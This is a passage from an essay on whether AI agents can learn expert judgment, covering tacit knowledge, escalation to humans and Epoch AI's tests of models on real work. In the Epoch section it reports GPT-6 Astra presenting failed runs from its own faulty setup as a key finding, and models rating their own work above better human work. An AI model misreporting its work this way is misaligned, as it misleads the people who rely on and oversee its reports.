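Until models learn to recognise more faults themselves, a fixed procedure may prompt some of the right doubts. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, in which a project team imagines that its plan has failed and each member takes two minutes to write down why. Before reporting March sales, an agent could assume that its total of $41,200 is wrong and list possible causes. These should include an incomplete list of orders, which the agent could then test for. The agent would do this every time, even when the total didn't look suspicious.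 The method would need testing with agents, which might list causes and then ignore them.

### Whether people have to state a skill before handing it over

There are two opposing views about the judgment that remains. The first is that people can't hand over judgment they can't state. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) gives the usual reason: language models learn from language, and people haven't put everything they know into words. For example, a fact-checker's article contains the source she used, but seldom the four search results she skipped or her reasons for skipping them.

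On the second view, nobody has to state the rules, because a model can learn them from examples, as a child learns to tell dogs from cats without a definition. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) defends a philosophical version of this view. It uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge, under which a system knows a rule if, roughly, one internal state causes all the behaviour that the rule describes. Davies denied that neural networks could meet this definition, but the paper argues that language models can. Even if they can, that doesn't show that any particular model has an auditor's judgment.

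Older evidence for the second view comes from a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein describe. In it, 29 clinicians classified 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from the 11 scales of a personality test. Goldberg then fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's judgments. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it applied the same weights every time, while people judge similar cases differently on different days.

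The clinicians didn't have to state their weights, so the first view is too strong. But Goldberg's formula could use only the 11 scales that the test provided, so it would have missed any other sign that mattered. The shared delivery address requires the judgment to notice such a sign.

According to *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026), verifiers trained on experts' ratings can learn expert preferences on a large scale, but they need many expensive ratings and may not work well in a new domain. The paper proposes basing the checks on written guidelines instead.

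### Rules drawn from what experts do

In a more recent experiment, a language model worked out experts' rules from their behaviour. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used real maths tutoring conversations with children in grades one to five. Each conversation ended with a mistake, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 times 9 + 2, and came with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert.

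GPT-4o read some of these conversations and listed the steps that the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, Cho and colleagues used three steps that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors. They gave each set of steps to GPT-4o and to a group of 85 to 99 people with no experience of tutoring maths, who then wrote replies to new mistakes.

GPT-4o and the novices both gave better replies with the steps drawn from the conversations than with the experts' own steps. The steps from the conversations seem to describe mainly how experts talk to a child who has made a mistake.

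GPT-4o also scored the replies for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded, so it may have favoured replies based on its own steps. Experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies as a check on these criteria and agreed fairly well with one another. The ratings don't measure whether children learned to multiply.

The result supports parts of both views. The experts' interviews left out something useful, as Polanyi would have expected, and a model could learn it from examples. But the novices learned the skill from written steps, much as new nurses learned the neonatal nurses' cues through a training programme. A skill that experts can't state today may therefore still be written down later.

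This suggests that records of good checks might be a better starting point for a checking agent's instructions than guidelines. AFP's guidelines barely helped SkillCheck until a model rewrote them as specific steps. To produce such records, a news agency would have to record its fact-checkers' searches, including the results they skipped and the leads they dropped. Tutoring also differs from fault detection because every conversation in the experiment ended with a known mistake, while an agent checking March sales doesn't know whether there is one.

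### When agents hand a decision to a person

An agent that can't resolve a doubt can ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how well eight models decide when to do this. They compared two costs. If the agent asks, the person spends time worth cℓ. If it acts and is wrong, the error costs cw. With a probability p of being right, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)cw. The agent should therefore escalate when:

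**p < 1 − cℓ ÷ cw**

If answering a question takes $5 of the shop owner's time and a mistake costs $20, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. If a mistake costs $500, the threshold rises to 99%.

The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. They then received their own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. In the main runs, they also received a figure for the typical accuracy of such predictions.

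Models responded very differently to the stated accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when it was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also compared the models' implied estimates of their own accuracy with their actual accuracy in 304 combinations of model and condition, and found overconfidence in 66% of them.

Stating the penalties and allowing more reasoning helped the models choose correctly. When an error was penalised four times as heavily as asking, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 62.0% to 78.8%. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on examples that worked through the calculation. It made almost no mistakes afterwards, even on a film recommendation task that wasn't in its training data.

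But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the trained model's score fell to about 84% because the model made up its own figure. It had learned the rule for weighing costs but was still poor at judging how likely it was to be right. That judgment is the harder part when faults are silent. An agent with 100 valid March orders and a success message would probably estimate a high chance of success and, following the formula, would not ask.

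Information from outside the model can help here. Yang and colleagues found that agents were somewhat less likely to accept wrong search results when labels stated how reliable the results were. For the shop, a label saying that the payments tool returns at most 100 orders would be more useful than the agent's own estimate of its confidence.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Broader evidence about judgment comes from Epoch AI, which twice tested whether models could do its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they apply to human employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

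Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, mistaking a fault in its data collection for a fact about the world, as the agent with the March orders did. A rule requiring a check of the set-up whenever many runs return nothing could catch this particular mistake, but an experienced researcher would probably have been suspicious without one.

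A graphic design task tested the second view more directly. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a simple one. The examples were in the prompt, so the result doesn't show what training on thousands of them would do.

A second round followed in November 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two are roughly equal on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings, which are failures to judge when to stop and which differences matter.

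The models also rated their own output above better work by people. This is a serious weakness in a checking agent, because a model that can't identify the better of two pieces of work will have trouble correcting its own. These results come from one organisation's tasks and graders, but the tasks are closer to real work than most benchmarks.

The gap is also narrowing. Epoch removed a basic chart task from its first round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt, and has partly automated that work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that evaluators judged 15.8% of Fable 5's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test was released. Better supporting software accounts for some of the increase. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet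 do open-ended AI research* tentatively concludes that open-ended research is still difficult for agents.

### Judgments that nobody has practised

Goldberg's formula and the tutoring experiment both transferred skill that the experts hadn't stated, which makes the strongest form of the first view hard to defend. The second view holds up better, but it depends on having examples with known outcomes. Models should therefore improve fastest at judgments that people can grade quickly, such as whether a chart is clear or whether a difference has the right explanation. They will probably improve more slowly at suspecting fraud, because even experts seldom learn whether their suspicions were right.

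Handing those cases to a person doesn't supply the missing skill. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judgment with statistical or mechanical methods, mostly in psychology and medicine. The methods were more accurate in 63 studies, about equal in 65, and less accurate in eight. Statistical methods have an advantage when cues are weak, because they use the cues consistently, and when cues are very reliable, because people's attention sometimes lapses. The shop owner may still need to approve a doubtful transaction because he is responsible for the money, even though he may be no better than the agent at recognising a false order.

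A company that supplies agents to many shops could give them more practice than any one accountant gets. Whenever an owner corrected a report, the company's software could store the tool outputs, the agent's answer and the cause of the error. If one report in 500 contained a fault that somebody later discovered, 10,000 shops would produce about 240 such examples a year. The company could train its model on them or have a model write rules from them, as Cho and colleagues did with the tutors. But the software would group undiscovered faults with correct answers, so the agent would learn to accept them.
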